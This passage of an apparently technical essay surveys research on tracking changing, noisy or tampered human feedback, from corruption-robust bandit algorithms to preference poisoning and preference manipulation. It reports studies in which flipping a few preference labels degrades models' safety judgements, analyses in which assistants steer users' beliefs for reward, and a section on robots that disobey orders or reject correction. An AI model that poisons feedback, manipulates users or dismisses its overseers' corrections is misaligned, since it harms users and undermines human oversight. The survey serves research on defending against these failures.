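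A few deliberate checks would prevent most of this loss. Tossing the second coin ten times in a row loses three heads on average if the designer's model is right. If the coin always lands heads, all ten tosses will be heads, which would happen only about 1 time in 1,000 under that model. Repeating the check every 10,000 rounds, in case the coin's behavior changes later, would lose about 30 heads over 100,000 rounds.

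## The case for holding on when feedback may be corrupted

A model of how tastes change doesn't help an assistant if the ratings are false. Suppose a user always likes 80% of terse answers and 40% of detailed ones, and somebody swaps the ratings of the two styles after 10,000 honest rounds. Every revision the assistant then makes is a mistake, because the user still wants terse answers. An assistant that sees ratings for both styles keeps favoring terse answers for another 10,000 rounds if it uses its complete record, but for only 100 if it uses the last 200 rounds. This slowness is a drawback when the user's tastes really change, but here it protects the user.

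The corruption budget C comes from the model of Lykouris and colleagues, in which the options' true averages stay fixed. In each round, the adversary knows the genuine rewards and all the learner's earlier choices, but not its next one. Lykouris and colleagues state their main guarantee for regret on the altered rewards, but it also holds for the genuine ones. The difference matters because, as Gupta and colleagues point out, EXP3 keeps its regret on the altered rewards to order √T no matter how large C is, since fake thumbs-ups make up for lost real ones in that measure.

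### How early tampering fools a learner

A complete record doesn't protect a learner that has yet to collect honest ratings. Active arm elimination, a standard bandit algorithm, tries all options in turn and permanently drops an option once its average trails another's by more than the sum of their error margins. Each margin is about √(log(T)/n) after n tries, where T is the total number of rounds. Suppose an attacker turns every early rating of a terse answer into a thumbs-down and every early rating of a detailed one into a thumbs-up. With 100,000 rounds, a 1% chance of failure and the constants that Lykouris and colleagues use, the assistant drops terse answers after about 71 ratings of each style. The attacker can stop after about 140 rounds, and the user loses about 40,000 thumbs-ups over the full 100,000.

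If the designer knows C, the simplest remedy is to add C/n to each margin. The best option then survives with high probability, whatever the adversary does within its budget. But the wider margins slow learning even when nobody tampers with the ratings. With C set to 1,000, the assistant writes about 6,700 detailed answers before dropping them, compared with 440 for ordinary margins (ignoring noise), which raises its loss from about 175 thumbs-ups to 2,700.

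### Parallel learners at different speeds

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of this loss, without needing to know C, by running several elimination learners, or layers, side by side. For T rounds they use about log₂ T layers, or 17 when T is 100,000, and each layer keeps its own record.

1. In each round, the algorithm picks layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ) and gives the small leftover probability to layer 1.
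2. The chosen layer tries whichever of its remaining options it has tried least and records the rating.
3. If one option's average in that layer is too far behind another's, the layer drops it. The margins include a small allowance for corruption.
4. All faster layers drop the same option. If the chosen layer has no options left, the algorithm uses one from the fastest layer that still has any.

The adversary must choose its alterations before the random draw, so it can't target a particular layer. Layer 10 makes about one in 1,024 choices, so it receives about one of every 1,000 altered ratings. It learns slowly, but its conclusions are reliable and can be used to correct the faster layers.

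To fool layer 1, the attacker from the earlier example now has to keep tampering for about 630 rounds. By then, layer 2 has received about 160 altered ratings, too few for it to drop anything. By about round 9,300, honest ratings outweigh the altered ones, so layer 2 drops detailed answers and layer 1 has to follow. The total loss over 100,000 rounds is about 4,000 thumbs-ups instead of 40,000. With no tampering, the layered learner loses about 2,000, because each layer has to try both styles for itself.

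These figures again use the constants in the theorem and ignore noise. Layer 10 would need about 1.5 million rounds to distinguish the two styles, which is too late to protect an assistant that gives 100,000 answers.

### Making corruption expire

The guarantee of Lykouris and colleagues multiplies C by the number of options and by the sum of 1/gap over the inferior options. Gupta and colleagues replaced this product with a sum, so C no longer multiplies the 1/gap terms. Their algorithm, BARBAR, runs in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. In each epoch, it estimates every option's gap using only data from the previous epoch, then tries the option a number of times equal to about 1/gap² multiplied by a logarithmic factor. It never drops an option permanently.

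Any corruption therefore has a limited effect. Shifting an option's average by g throughout an epoch of N rounds takes about g × N of corruption. This can mislead the learner in the next epoch, but after that the altered ratings no longer directly affect its estimates. So a learner can be protected against false feedback without keeping every old rating. BARBAR discards old ratings on a fixed schedule, and the period it draws on grows longer as learning continues.

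An attacker can still exploit the epoch lengths by making all options look equal for one epoch, which can make the next K times longer than it should be. This is why BARBAR's bound contains K × C. Gupta and colleagues left open whether a learner could avoid the factor K without further assumptions. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) showed that it could, by fixing the epoch lengths in advance and giving the spare rounds to the option that did best in the previous epoch. The table compares the bounds, without constants and logarithms, for C = 1,000 and ten options, nine of which are 10 percentage points worse than the best.

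| Source | Order of regret | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K × C × Σ 1/gap | 900,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | K × C + Σ 1/gap | 10,090 |
| Hu and Chen | C + Σ 1/gap | 1,090 |

Hu and Chen list earlier algorithms with the same dependence on C, but those solve an optimization problem in every round. The algorithm in *Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) also avoids that computation, and its regret is of order log T + C when the gaps are treated as constants.

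The constants are large, as they were for MASTER. With two styles and a 1% chance of failure, BARBAR's first two epochs take more than 100,000 rounds, and the assistant chooses both styles equally often throughout. Even if all ratings are honest, it loses 20,000 thumbs-ups, as many as it would by flipping a coin. The version by Hu and Chen loses about 14,000. A designer could try smaller constants, but the proofs wouldn't cover them.

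### Why the loss must grow with C

In the worst case, every algorithm's loss grows at least in proportion to C. Suppose the adversary raises the apparent approval of detailed answers from 40% to 80%, the same as for terse ones. This uses 0.4 of its budget per round, so a budget of 1,000 lasts 2,500 rounds. The assistant would see the same ratings if detailed answers were the better style and the adversary were inflating terse ones. In at least one of these two cases, it picks the better style at most half the time on average, so it loses at least 0.2 thumbs-ups per round, or 500 in total. Lykouris and colleagues give a similar example in which the learner loses C/2, and Gupta and colleagues stress that knowing C in advance doesn't help.

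If options share features, the loss also depends on what the adversary knows. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of measuring corruption when rewards are a weighted sum of d features. The measure used so far counts the largest alteration to any option in each round, and the best possible regret is then of order d√T + √d × C. The other measure counts only alterations to the option the learner chose, which suits an adversary that sees an answer before deciding whether to falsify its rating. The best possible regret is then of order d√T + d × C. With ten features, each unit of corruption adds about 3.2 to the regret under the first measure and about 10 under the second. A learner must choose at random to get the smaller figure, because an adversary can predict a deterministic learner's choices.

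### Flipped comparisons

With preference feedback, the adversary flips the outcome of a comparison. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (2024) considers a learner that repeatedly compares two options described by d features, while an adversary flips at most C of the outcomes. The best achievable regret is of order

(d√T + d × C)/κ

where κ is the smallest slope of the function that turns reward differences into choice probabilities. In the Bradley-Terry model, κ is about 0.1 if rewards differ by at most 2. As long as C is below about √T, or 316 flips in 100,000 comparisons, the flips don't change the order of the loss.

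The algorithm reaches this rate by giving less weight to comparisons it is uncertain about. A single flipped comparison can change the learner's estimate a lot when it has little evidence about a feature, such as humor, but makes little difference for a well-studied feature such as length. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use the same kind of weights for an agent that has to avoid rare bad outcomes, which they judge by its average result in the worst fraction α of cases. For the worst 5%, the noise term in their bound is 4.5 times larger than for the ordinary average, and the corruption term is 20 times larger. In their simulations with four kinds of attack, the weighting consistently reduced regret.

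People's mistakes may also become smaller as they learn what they like. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) models this with corruption that shifts the reward difference in round t by at most about t^(ρ−1), where ρ lies between 0 and 1, so the total is of order T^ρ. The paper proves that regret is still at least of order d × max(√T, T^ρ), even if the learner knows ρ and can rely on the later comparisons. The shrinking limit doesn't make this easier than arbitrary corruption because an adversary who applies just the last round's limit, T^(ρ−1), in every round already reaches a total of T^ρ, without needing the larger early limits.

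Their algorithm reaches this rate, up to logarithmic factors, by learning more slowly. It compares its current answer with a slightly changed one and moves a small step toward the winner. Over T = 100,000 rounds, the step factor is about 18 times smaller for ρ = 0.75 than for ρ = 0.5. If the designer doesn't know how much corruption to expect, the smaller steps keep average regret shrinking for total corruption up to nearly T^0.875 (about 24,000), instead of T^0.75 (about 5,600). But when feedback is honest, they raise the loss in some environments from order T^0.5 (about 320) to at least order T^0.75 (about 5,600).

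### A fixed share of bad data

Developers often train on a finished dataset. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker has altered a fraction ε of the comparisons in such a dataset, changing either the judgments or the behavior they refer to. The method fits a reward model, sets aside the fraction ε of comparisons that the model fits worst, refits it to the rest, and repeats until the fit stops improving. It then considers all reward models that are still plausible. Where the data cover the possible behaviors less evenly, it chooses the behavior with the highest worst-case reward across those models.

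How well this works depends on how evenly the dataset covers the possible behaviors. With the best coverage, the remaining error is roughly proportional to ε. Under weaker conditions, it is of order √ε or ε^(1/4). For ε = 1%, these come to about 0.01, 0.1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. More data of the same quality doesn't remove this error, because the number of bad comparisons grows in proportion. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the analysis to several agents.

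In real datasets, far more than 1% of judgments may be unreliable. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) cites a range of 20% to 40% for noisy preference pairs. If the errors follow a known pattern, developers can reverse their effect. Suppose people prefer one answer 73% of the time and 30% of the labels flip at random. The answer then wins 59% of the recorded comparisons, and subtracting 0.3 from 0.59 and dividing the result by 0.4 recovers the 73%. This correction fails against an attacker who chooses which labels to flip.

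Experiments with language models show that a small number of such flips can do damage. In *SAFER* (2025), researchers flipped the 0.5% to 5% of preference labels most relevant to safety. The reward models became much worse at judging safety but kept most of their ability to judge ordinary chat. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that process images and text. Altering 2% of the preference pairs often produced the attacker's intended behavior, while ordinary performance stayed high. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single ordinary user's votes could lastingly change a feedback-trained model's outputs for all users, including its factual claims. According to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025), the earlier PoisonBench benchmark found that even small shares of bad preference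 data can have disproportionately large effects.

These experiments support the case for resistance, especially since average quality scores barely reflect the damage. They don't show how well the robust algorithms above would have protected these models. Cleaned datasets are also hard to check. *Clean First, Align Later* (2025), a benchmark of data-cleaning methods, evaluates each method by the model trained on the data it cleaned, because no reference labels show which human preferences were wrong. It therefore can't measure how many sincere judgments a method discards.

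### Several imperfect sources

Asking more people seems an obvious defense against one person's bad ratings. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, work out how far it goes. In each of T rounds, M sources compare the agent's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would prefer the agent's behavior with some probability p, and source m prefers it with probability pₘ. Each source's deviations |pₘ − p| add up to at most ω over all rounds. Leaving out logarithms and the complexity of the reward model, and assuming that the agent knows how its actions affect its surroundings, the regret of their algorithm is of order

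√(T/M) + ω

They also prove that every learner must lose at least on the order of the larger term. The table shows the sum for 100,000 rounds.

| Sources | ω = 0 | ω = 100 | ω = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 316 | 416 | 1,316 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 1,100 |
| 100 | 32 | 132 | 1,032 |

An ω of 1,000 means an average deviation of only one percentage point per comparison. At that level, going from one source to 100 reduces the total by about a fifth. Extra sources average out independent noise, but they may all share a bias, such as one toward longer answers. Adding sources helps little once ω exceeds about √(T/M), which is 100 for ten sources.

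Treating imperfect sources as unbiased is much worse. Shi and colleagues construct an environment in which a learner that weights all labels equally has regret of order ω√T, up to the maximum of T. For ω = 100, that is about 32,000. Their algorithm avoids this by giving less weight to comparisons on which it has little evidence so far. But the designer has to give it an upper limit on ω. If that limit is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and the only bound left is the trivial one that the agent can't lose more than 1 per round.

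The analysis treats every disagreement with the ideal judge as an error. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that sources may disagree because people want different things, and leave that case to future work.

### When the change is real

All these guarantees compare the learner with a fixed truth. Liu and colleagues also consider reward weights that vary freely, but in that case they measure static regret, which can be zero even for an assistant that ignores a real change in the user's taste.

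Suppose the user's taste really reverses halfway through 100,000 rounds. If we count the change as corruption, it accounts for 20,000 of C by the end. A bound of order C then guarantees nothing better than never switching, which also loses 20,000 thumbs-ups. Both figures double if the horizon doubles. Shi and colleagues prove the corresponding result for comparisons, showing that no algorithm can guarantee that its average loss shrinks if ω grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

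The layered learner would hardly switch. By the halfway point, its first five layers, which together make 97% of the choices, have permanently dropped detailed answers. It loses about 19,700 of the 20,000 thumbs-ups at stake. BARBAR would eventually switch, because it never drops an option and uses only feedback from the previous epoch. But its epochs keep growing, so the longer an assistant has been in service, the longer it takes to correct itself. Setting aside the comparisons that fit worst has a similar flaw. If 5% of a dataset was collected after a real change and the designer sets ε to 5%, the method may discard exactly those comparisons.

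A designer could instead tell the assistant to hold on only until tampering within some budget can no longer explain the new ratings. With a budget of 1,000 and a swap of 40 percentage points, that takes 2,500 rounds. If the user's taste has really changed, the assistant loses 0.4 thumbs-ups per round, or 1,000 in total, which is one for each unit of tampering the designer chose to tolerate.

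## The case for following only changes the person would endorse

The four views so far differ on how soon an agent should follow a change in people's preferences, but they all assume that it should follow any real change. On the fifth view, an agent shouldn't follow some real changes at all, so we need to decide whether it should follow a change before deciding how fast.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Nobody has tampered with the feedback, and the change is clear from a single message, so better tests for drift or corruption wouldn't tell the assistant what to do. The case is harder if the assistant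 helped change her mind. It may have learned that soothing her worries about her health earns better ratings than encouraging her to eat well.

### When the agent can change the person

Carroll and colleagues model such cases as dynamic-reward Markov decision processes, or DR-MDPs. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent's actions change the state of the world, and a fixed reward function scores the results. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything that affects how they judge the agent's behavior, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function Rθ, and an action can change θ as well as the world:

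T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) = probability of the next world state s and cognitive state θ, given the current ones and the agent's action a

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can either show a man named Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes Bob a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary views. Ordinary Bob rates each exposure at −100, Bob the conspiracy theorist rates it at +100, and doing nothing is worth 0. By Bob's ordinary preferences, the system should never show him the theories, even if he came to like them, while by his preferences as a conspiracy theorist, it should always show them, even if he stopped liking them. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if, as here, no policy is best by every reward function the person might come to have.

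Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, scoring each step by Bob's preferences at that step. The first exposure scores −100 and every later one scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two, 100 after three and 800 after ten, whereas doing nothing always scores 0. If the system plans for three or more steps, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one.

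This can happen without anyone intending it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximize clicks over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. They also consider simple DR-MDPs with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. They prove that a system with a long enough horizon will cause the change if the person's average reward afterward can exceed the best average available without it.

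Dynamic regret barely measures the problem. If the benchmark uses Bob's current preferences in each round, the system has a regret of 100 in the first round and none afterward, because from then on it gives him exactly what he now wants. Over 10,000 rounds, its average regret is 0.01 per round on a scale from −100 to 100.

The variation budget V is also hard to interpret here, because using it assumes that the agent doesn't cause the changes. Bob's rating of conspiracy theories jumps from 0 to 1 on a 0-to-1 scale, which uses one unit of V, but only if the system shows him the theories. A designer who estimates V from past ratings is therefore partly measuring the agent's own influence. If an assistant makes its users' tastes less stable, the estimate rises, the memory rule gives a shorter memory, and the assistant follows the changes it has caused even faster.

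Stopping the agent from planning ahead would remove its incentive to influence Bob, since that influence doesn't increase its total reward within two steps. But a short horizon can encourage other harmful influence. In another example from the paper, clickbait gives a user more reward at first but leaves them disillusioned with the recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead always serves clickbait, while one with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. A long horizon accounts for some delayed harms of influence but makes other kinds of influence more rewarding, so no single horizon removes the incentive in every case.

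### How initial preferences become locked in

An agent could instead judge everything by the preferences the person had at the start. It would leave Bob alone if he started with his ordinary views, but if he started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories and try to bring him back if he dropped them. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They suggest that developers risk lock-in when they train a reward model once and then optimize an agent against it. A therapy chatbot trained on a user's initial preferences might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would otherwise have come to question.

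Periodically retraining the reward model may not help if the agent has kept the person's preferences from changing, because the person will express the same preferences again. Methods that resist corruption carry a similar risk, since they protect early conclusions from later feedback whether or not those conclusions were good.

A fixed standard also doesn't guarantee that the agent will leave the person unchanged. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants to be a poet even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life and rate every step at −10. An assistant that follows his original wish would push him into poetry and keep him there.

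### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an agent whose actions can change the person. The table shows which preferences each objective uses and what the agent does about Bob's conspiracy theories and Derek's poetry.

| Objective | Preferences used to judge each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at that step | Shows the theories | Does nothing |
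| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Shows the theories | Pushes him until the last step |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Does nothing, unless he starts as a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the agent | Does nothing | Pushes him |
| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, but the agent may not alter how they develop | Does nothing | Does nothing |
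| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Does nothing, unless he is a conspiracy theorist | Pushes him |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Does nothing | Does nothing |

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, comes closest of these to a rule of endorsement. The agent's policy must be at least as good as inaction by every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the agent picks one for which no other is better by some reward functions and worse by none. It may therefore influence people, but only in ways where no possible version of them would prefer that it had done nothing.

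This often leaves the agent with nothing to do. The paper gives an example with the same mathematical structure as Bob's case, in which an AI personal trainer can nudge a tired user to exercise. The user dislikes the nudges while tired but welcomes them once energized. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to the conspiracy theories, but ParetoUD forbids both. No objective that depends only on the rewards and transitions can distinguish the two cases.

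Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk harmful influence or are too cautious to be practical. They doubt that there is a definitive notion of optimal behavior when preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic about finding acceptable compromises, since people help each other without such a notion. They also consider standard reinforcement learning from human feedback similar to the final-reward objective. Raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can score well by persuading them, for example through flattery.

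### Finding out what people endorse

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that developers should govern how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop, not only whether the systems satisfy them. They want that development to be coherent, grounded in accurate beliefs, protected from manipulation and endorsed by the person on reflection. They distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. Alice's request for fast food may be a short-term want that conflicts with a practical goal. An assistant could quickly follow changes in a user's wants that don't conflict with the user's goals and values.

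But people's goals and values change too, so whether they endorse a change depends on when they are asked. Alice may be content with her new diet even if her earlier self would have found it horrifying. An assistant that needs only her later approval can get it by changing her, but one that needs her earlier approval can never let her outgrow her first instructions.

People's answers are also unreliable evidence of what they want. *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that participants often mentioned quality and personalization, but neither predicted which emails they preferred help with. Kanwal and Tran add that how a question is asked can affect the answer. For instance, people favor a medical treatment more when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate.

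Asking again later avoids some of these problems. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, eight people spent two weeks using a browser extension that asked them to rate conversations with language models, then asked again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Of 182 conversations, 71 received a second rating. Trust changed significantly, mostly downward, and participants attributed this to checking the answers against what had happened rather than to the passage of time. Revisions like these are good candidates for an agent to follow, because the person has learned something. However, the sample is very small, and the extension doesn't determine which rating is correct.

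In the survey *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to sway users. They wanted to make their own decisions or worried about bias.

### Changed reasoning or noise in kidney decisions

An agent that follows only endorsed changes must also recognize when someone's reasoning has changed. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how far choices alone can reveal this. They asked people to decide which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents and past violent crimes. The study had five sessions of 60 comparisons each, spaced about two days apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions.

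Six comparisons appeared twice in every session. On average, participants gave an answer other than their usual one about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the comparison involved many tradeoffs. These are decisions about who gets a lifesaving organ, and no AI system was trying to persuade participants between sessions.

To distinguish changed reasoning from noise, Keswani and colleagues measured two kinds of stability. Response stability is the share of a participant's answers to a repeated comparison that match their most common answer. Model stability concerns the reasoning behind the answers. For each session, the researchers fitted a simple model of how much weight the participant gave to each feature. They then compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

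model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 90% of the pairs and chance alone would produce 50%, model stability is 0.8. Splitting participants at the median of each measure gives four groups.

| Repeated answers | Fitted models | Participants | Pattern over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
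| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features over time, after starting with more |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features, with little change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features, and their weights shifted a lot |

Participants with unstable answers but stable models seem to have fixed views and noisy judgment, so a learner should average their answers over a long period. If the models change while the repeated answers stay the same, a real change of reasoning is more plausible, and the learner should give recent answers more weight.

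The largest group is the hardest to interpret. Someone who flipped a coin for every comparison would give unstable answers, and the models fitted to those answers would differ from session to session, even though the person's reasoning hadn't changed. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that random responses may explain some of the instability in this group. They can't fully explain the clearer trends either. People who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them, a change an AI system should follow, or they may have been tired, a change it should ignore. The researchers conclude that developers can't distinguish these explanations using choices alone and need to collect people's reasons as well.

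Instability also made people harder to predict. A neural network based on the Bradley-Terry model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants who were unstable on both measures than for those who were stable on both. For a fine-tuned GPT-2 language model, the difference was 5 points. The paper gives this range as "5-16%", but the figures are percentage-point differences between error rates, not relative increases. For the group unstable on both measures, predictions also got worse as the training data aged, significantly so for three of the four training sessions.

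### Alignment to evolving social norms

The kidney study lasted about two weeks at most. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use a mathematical model to explore what may happen over much longer periods if everyone has a personal assistant. The Google DeepMind researchers represent a person's values as a list of numbers V. A second list, E, represents the values that would work best in current social conditions. The assistant keeps its own estimate M of the person's values, which it updates by discounting:

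new M = (1 − λ) × M + λ × V

This is the familiar discounted average with γ = 1 − λ, so the assistant's memory length is 1/λ. The person's values also change in each round. Leaving out the influence of friends and random exploration, the change is

change in V = α × (M − V) + w × (E − V)

The first term is the assistant's influence, which pulls the person back toward the assistant's record of what they used to value. The second is the person's own learning from experience. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though it measures how strongly the assistant influences the person.

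Suppose E moves at a steady speed. In the long run, V and M move at the same speed but lag behind. M can keep pace only if it trails V by 1/λ rounds of movement. The assistant's pull then makes V trail E by

(1 + α/λ)/w rounds

The table uses the paper's default values for the person, α = 0.1 and w = 0.05.

| Assistant's memory length | Person's lag behind conditions | Assistant's lag behind the person |
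|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 20 rounds | – |
| 2 rounds | 24 rounds | 2 rounds |
| 10 rounds | 40 rounds | 10 rounds |
| 100 rounds | 220 rounds | 100 rounds |

In the ordinary tracking problem, a long memory makes the agent lag. Here it also makes the person lag, and the person's added lag is larger than the assistant's own. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady movement, the combined error of person and assistant always grows with α.

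People may not notice, because they judge the assistant by how well it matches their current values, and α has no effect on that match. The researchers call this a trust trap. With their default settings and a memory of 100 rounds, people would still rely on the assistant 82% of the time, even though their combined utility would be about half its maximum. Sycophancy makes the trap harder to escape by hiding how outdated the assistant's estimate is.

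The researchers also simulated sudden changes, with 1,000 pairs of people and assistants in the standard setup. Recovery took longer as α rose, and much longer when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme change, people with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 stayed poorly adapted and kept using their assistants heavily.

Society may also change more slowly. In an extension of the model, social conditions depend partly on what people value, as they do when institutions respond to public opinion. If institutions respond at the same rate as people learn, conditions change at half the speed of the outside pressure without assistants, a third with assistants that remember ten rounds, and a twelfth with assistants that remember 100.

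The model leaves out noisy ratings, the main reason for a long memory, so its results are weaker support for very short memories than they seem. The assistant sees V exactly and therefore loses nothing by forgetting quickly. The researchers warn that rapid updates could cause oscillation in practice. The model also assumes that a person's own learning leads toward the right values, so it doesn't cover someone like Bob, whose new experiences lead him astray.

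Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, in which the assistant weakens its influence and updates its estimate faster whenever the person's values are far from E. This works in simulation, where E is given, but a real assistant would have to judge for itself which values suit current circumstances.

### The danger of an agent that judges its own feedback

An agent that can dismiss feedback as illegitimate may also dismiss attempts to correct it. If the assistant decides that Alice's new request doesn't reflect her real values, it will refuse. An agent with mistaken values could reject its developers' corrections in the same way, and it would resist more firmly the more confident it was.

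*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes a simple version of this problem. In each round, a person gives a robot an order, and the robot decides whether to obey. It estimates the person's preferences from all orders so far and takes the action that is best by that estimate. If its model of the person is correct, the best robot of this kind does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better when the person sometimes gives bad orders. It can only do better by sometimes disobeying. In simulations, its obedience fell as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person.

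The model treats the person's preferences as fixed. If those preferences changed after a long history, the robot would mistake sensible new orders for errors, and its confidence would lead it to reject legitimate corrections as well as bad orders.

A robot can also disobey because its model leaves out something people care about. Suppose it scores answers only on detail and warmth, and it can write an answer that is low, medium or high on both. No weighting of the two features makes the medium answer the single best choice. A person might want that answer for a reason outside the robot's model, such as reading time. The robot would then have no reason to comply, however often the person repeated the order. Milli and colleagues found that missing features make a robot less obedient than it should be, while irrelevant extra features make it more obedient. They recommend erring on the side of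 obedience and suggest that a robot obey when it detects that its model is missing something.

Developers may also find disobedience harder to interpret if an agent has its own values. According to a comment in the online discussion *Claude's new constitution*, refusal to cooperate is a clear warning sign only if developers built the system just to follow instructions. If they gave it complicated goals, the refusal might be a malfunction or what they intended.

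### Separating instructions from ratings

One reply is to treat explicit correction differently from statistical feedback. An instruction from someone with the authority to give it takes effect at once, whether or not the agent agrees. Ratings, clicks and comparisons change the agent's behavior gradually, and the agent may discount them if it suspects noise, manipulation or its own influence on the people giving them. The agent can then judge evidence about what people want but cannot veto a correction.

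This division makes statistical sense. In the running example, a thumbs-up for a detailed answer is twice as likely if the user now prefers detail (80%) as if they don't (40%), so one click is weak evidence. If users are 100 times as likely to ask for detailed answers when they want them as when they don't, one request provides as much evidence as almost seven thumbs-ups in a row. Instructions are also rare enough that a developer can check who sent them, which is much harder with millions of clicks.

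An instruction from the user can save a lot of time. In the earlier example of a real reversal of taste, the user lost 1,000 thumbs-ups while the assistant ruled out tampering, and a single instruction would have prevented that loss. But the instruction has to override the ratings, because if the assistant treated it only as strong evidence, thousands of old ratings could still outweigh it.

Developers' published principles partly follow this approach. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) tells models to resolve conflicts through a chain of command, though it adds that models in use don't yet fully reflect the document. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but its models should not pursue that goal autonomously. They should follow the Model Spec and applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*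 (2026) gives its model Claude more room for ethical judgment. Claude may object to instructions it finds clearly unethical but must not undermine human oversight.

A developer can also correct a model without waiting for the ratings to change, as OpenAI did when it withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025. The speed of the correction then depends on how quickly people notice the problem, not on the learner's memory length.

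The rule about instructions works best when the person giving them is independent of the agent's influence. If an assistant has already made Bob a conspiracy theorist, he will explicitly ask for more, and under the rule the assistant must comply. A developer could forbid this with an instruction that ranks above Bob's, but the developer would then be deciding which of Bob's preferences should count, as in the privileged-reward objective. Alice's case is difficult because both of her instructions are explicit and she meant the earlier one to bind her later self. If the latest instruction always takes effect at once, she gets the fast food. She could protect her original plan by saying in advance how she may cancel it, for example only after a day's delay.

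## Whether the rates hold when the feedback is human comparisons

Most of the bounds so far assume numerical rewards, but developers mostly train language models on comparisons. A designer can use the same memory rule for comparisons if the same bounds apply; otherwise, the advice on how fast to forget needs a different basis.

### Learning from pairs

Bandit researchers study comparisons as dueling bandits. In each round, the learner picks two options and sees which one wins. The margin of one option over another is its chance of beating the other minus 1/2. Regret for the round is the currently best option's average margin over the two the learner picked.

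Suppose the user prefers detailed answers to terse ones 73% of the time. Showing two terse answers adds 0.23 to the regret, showing one of each adds 0.115, and showing two detailed answers adds nothing. But the assistant can learn which style the user prefers only by showing one of each, so it has to keep offering the worse style to notice a change.

Up to logarithmic factors, the best achievable dynamic regret grows at the same rates with pairwise comparisons as with numerical rewards. In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) give an algorithm for K options and T rounds whose regret is of order √(K(L+1)T) for L breakpoints and (KV)^(1/3) × T^(2/3) for a variation budget V, and they prove matching lower bounds. V is the largest change in any pair's chance of winning from one round to the next, summed over the rounds. For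 three options, 100,000 rounds and V = 1, the second formula gives about 3,100, leaving out constants.

The algorithm runs two copies of EXP3 against each other. Each copy picks one of the two options and earns 1 if its option wins, so both learn to pick options that are hard to beat. After every round, the algorithm adds a small share of the total weight to every option, so that an option that has lost often can regain weight quickly when preferences change. The designer must know L or V to tune the algorithm. If L is unknown, the guarantee weakens to order (L+1) × √(KT), which for three options and nine breakpoints is about 5,500 instead of 1,700.

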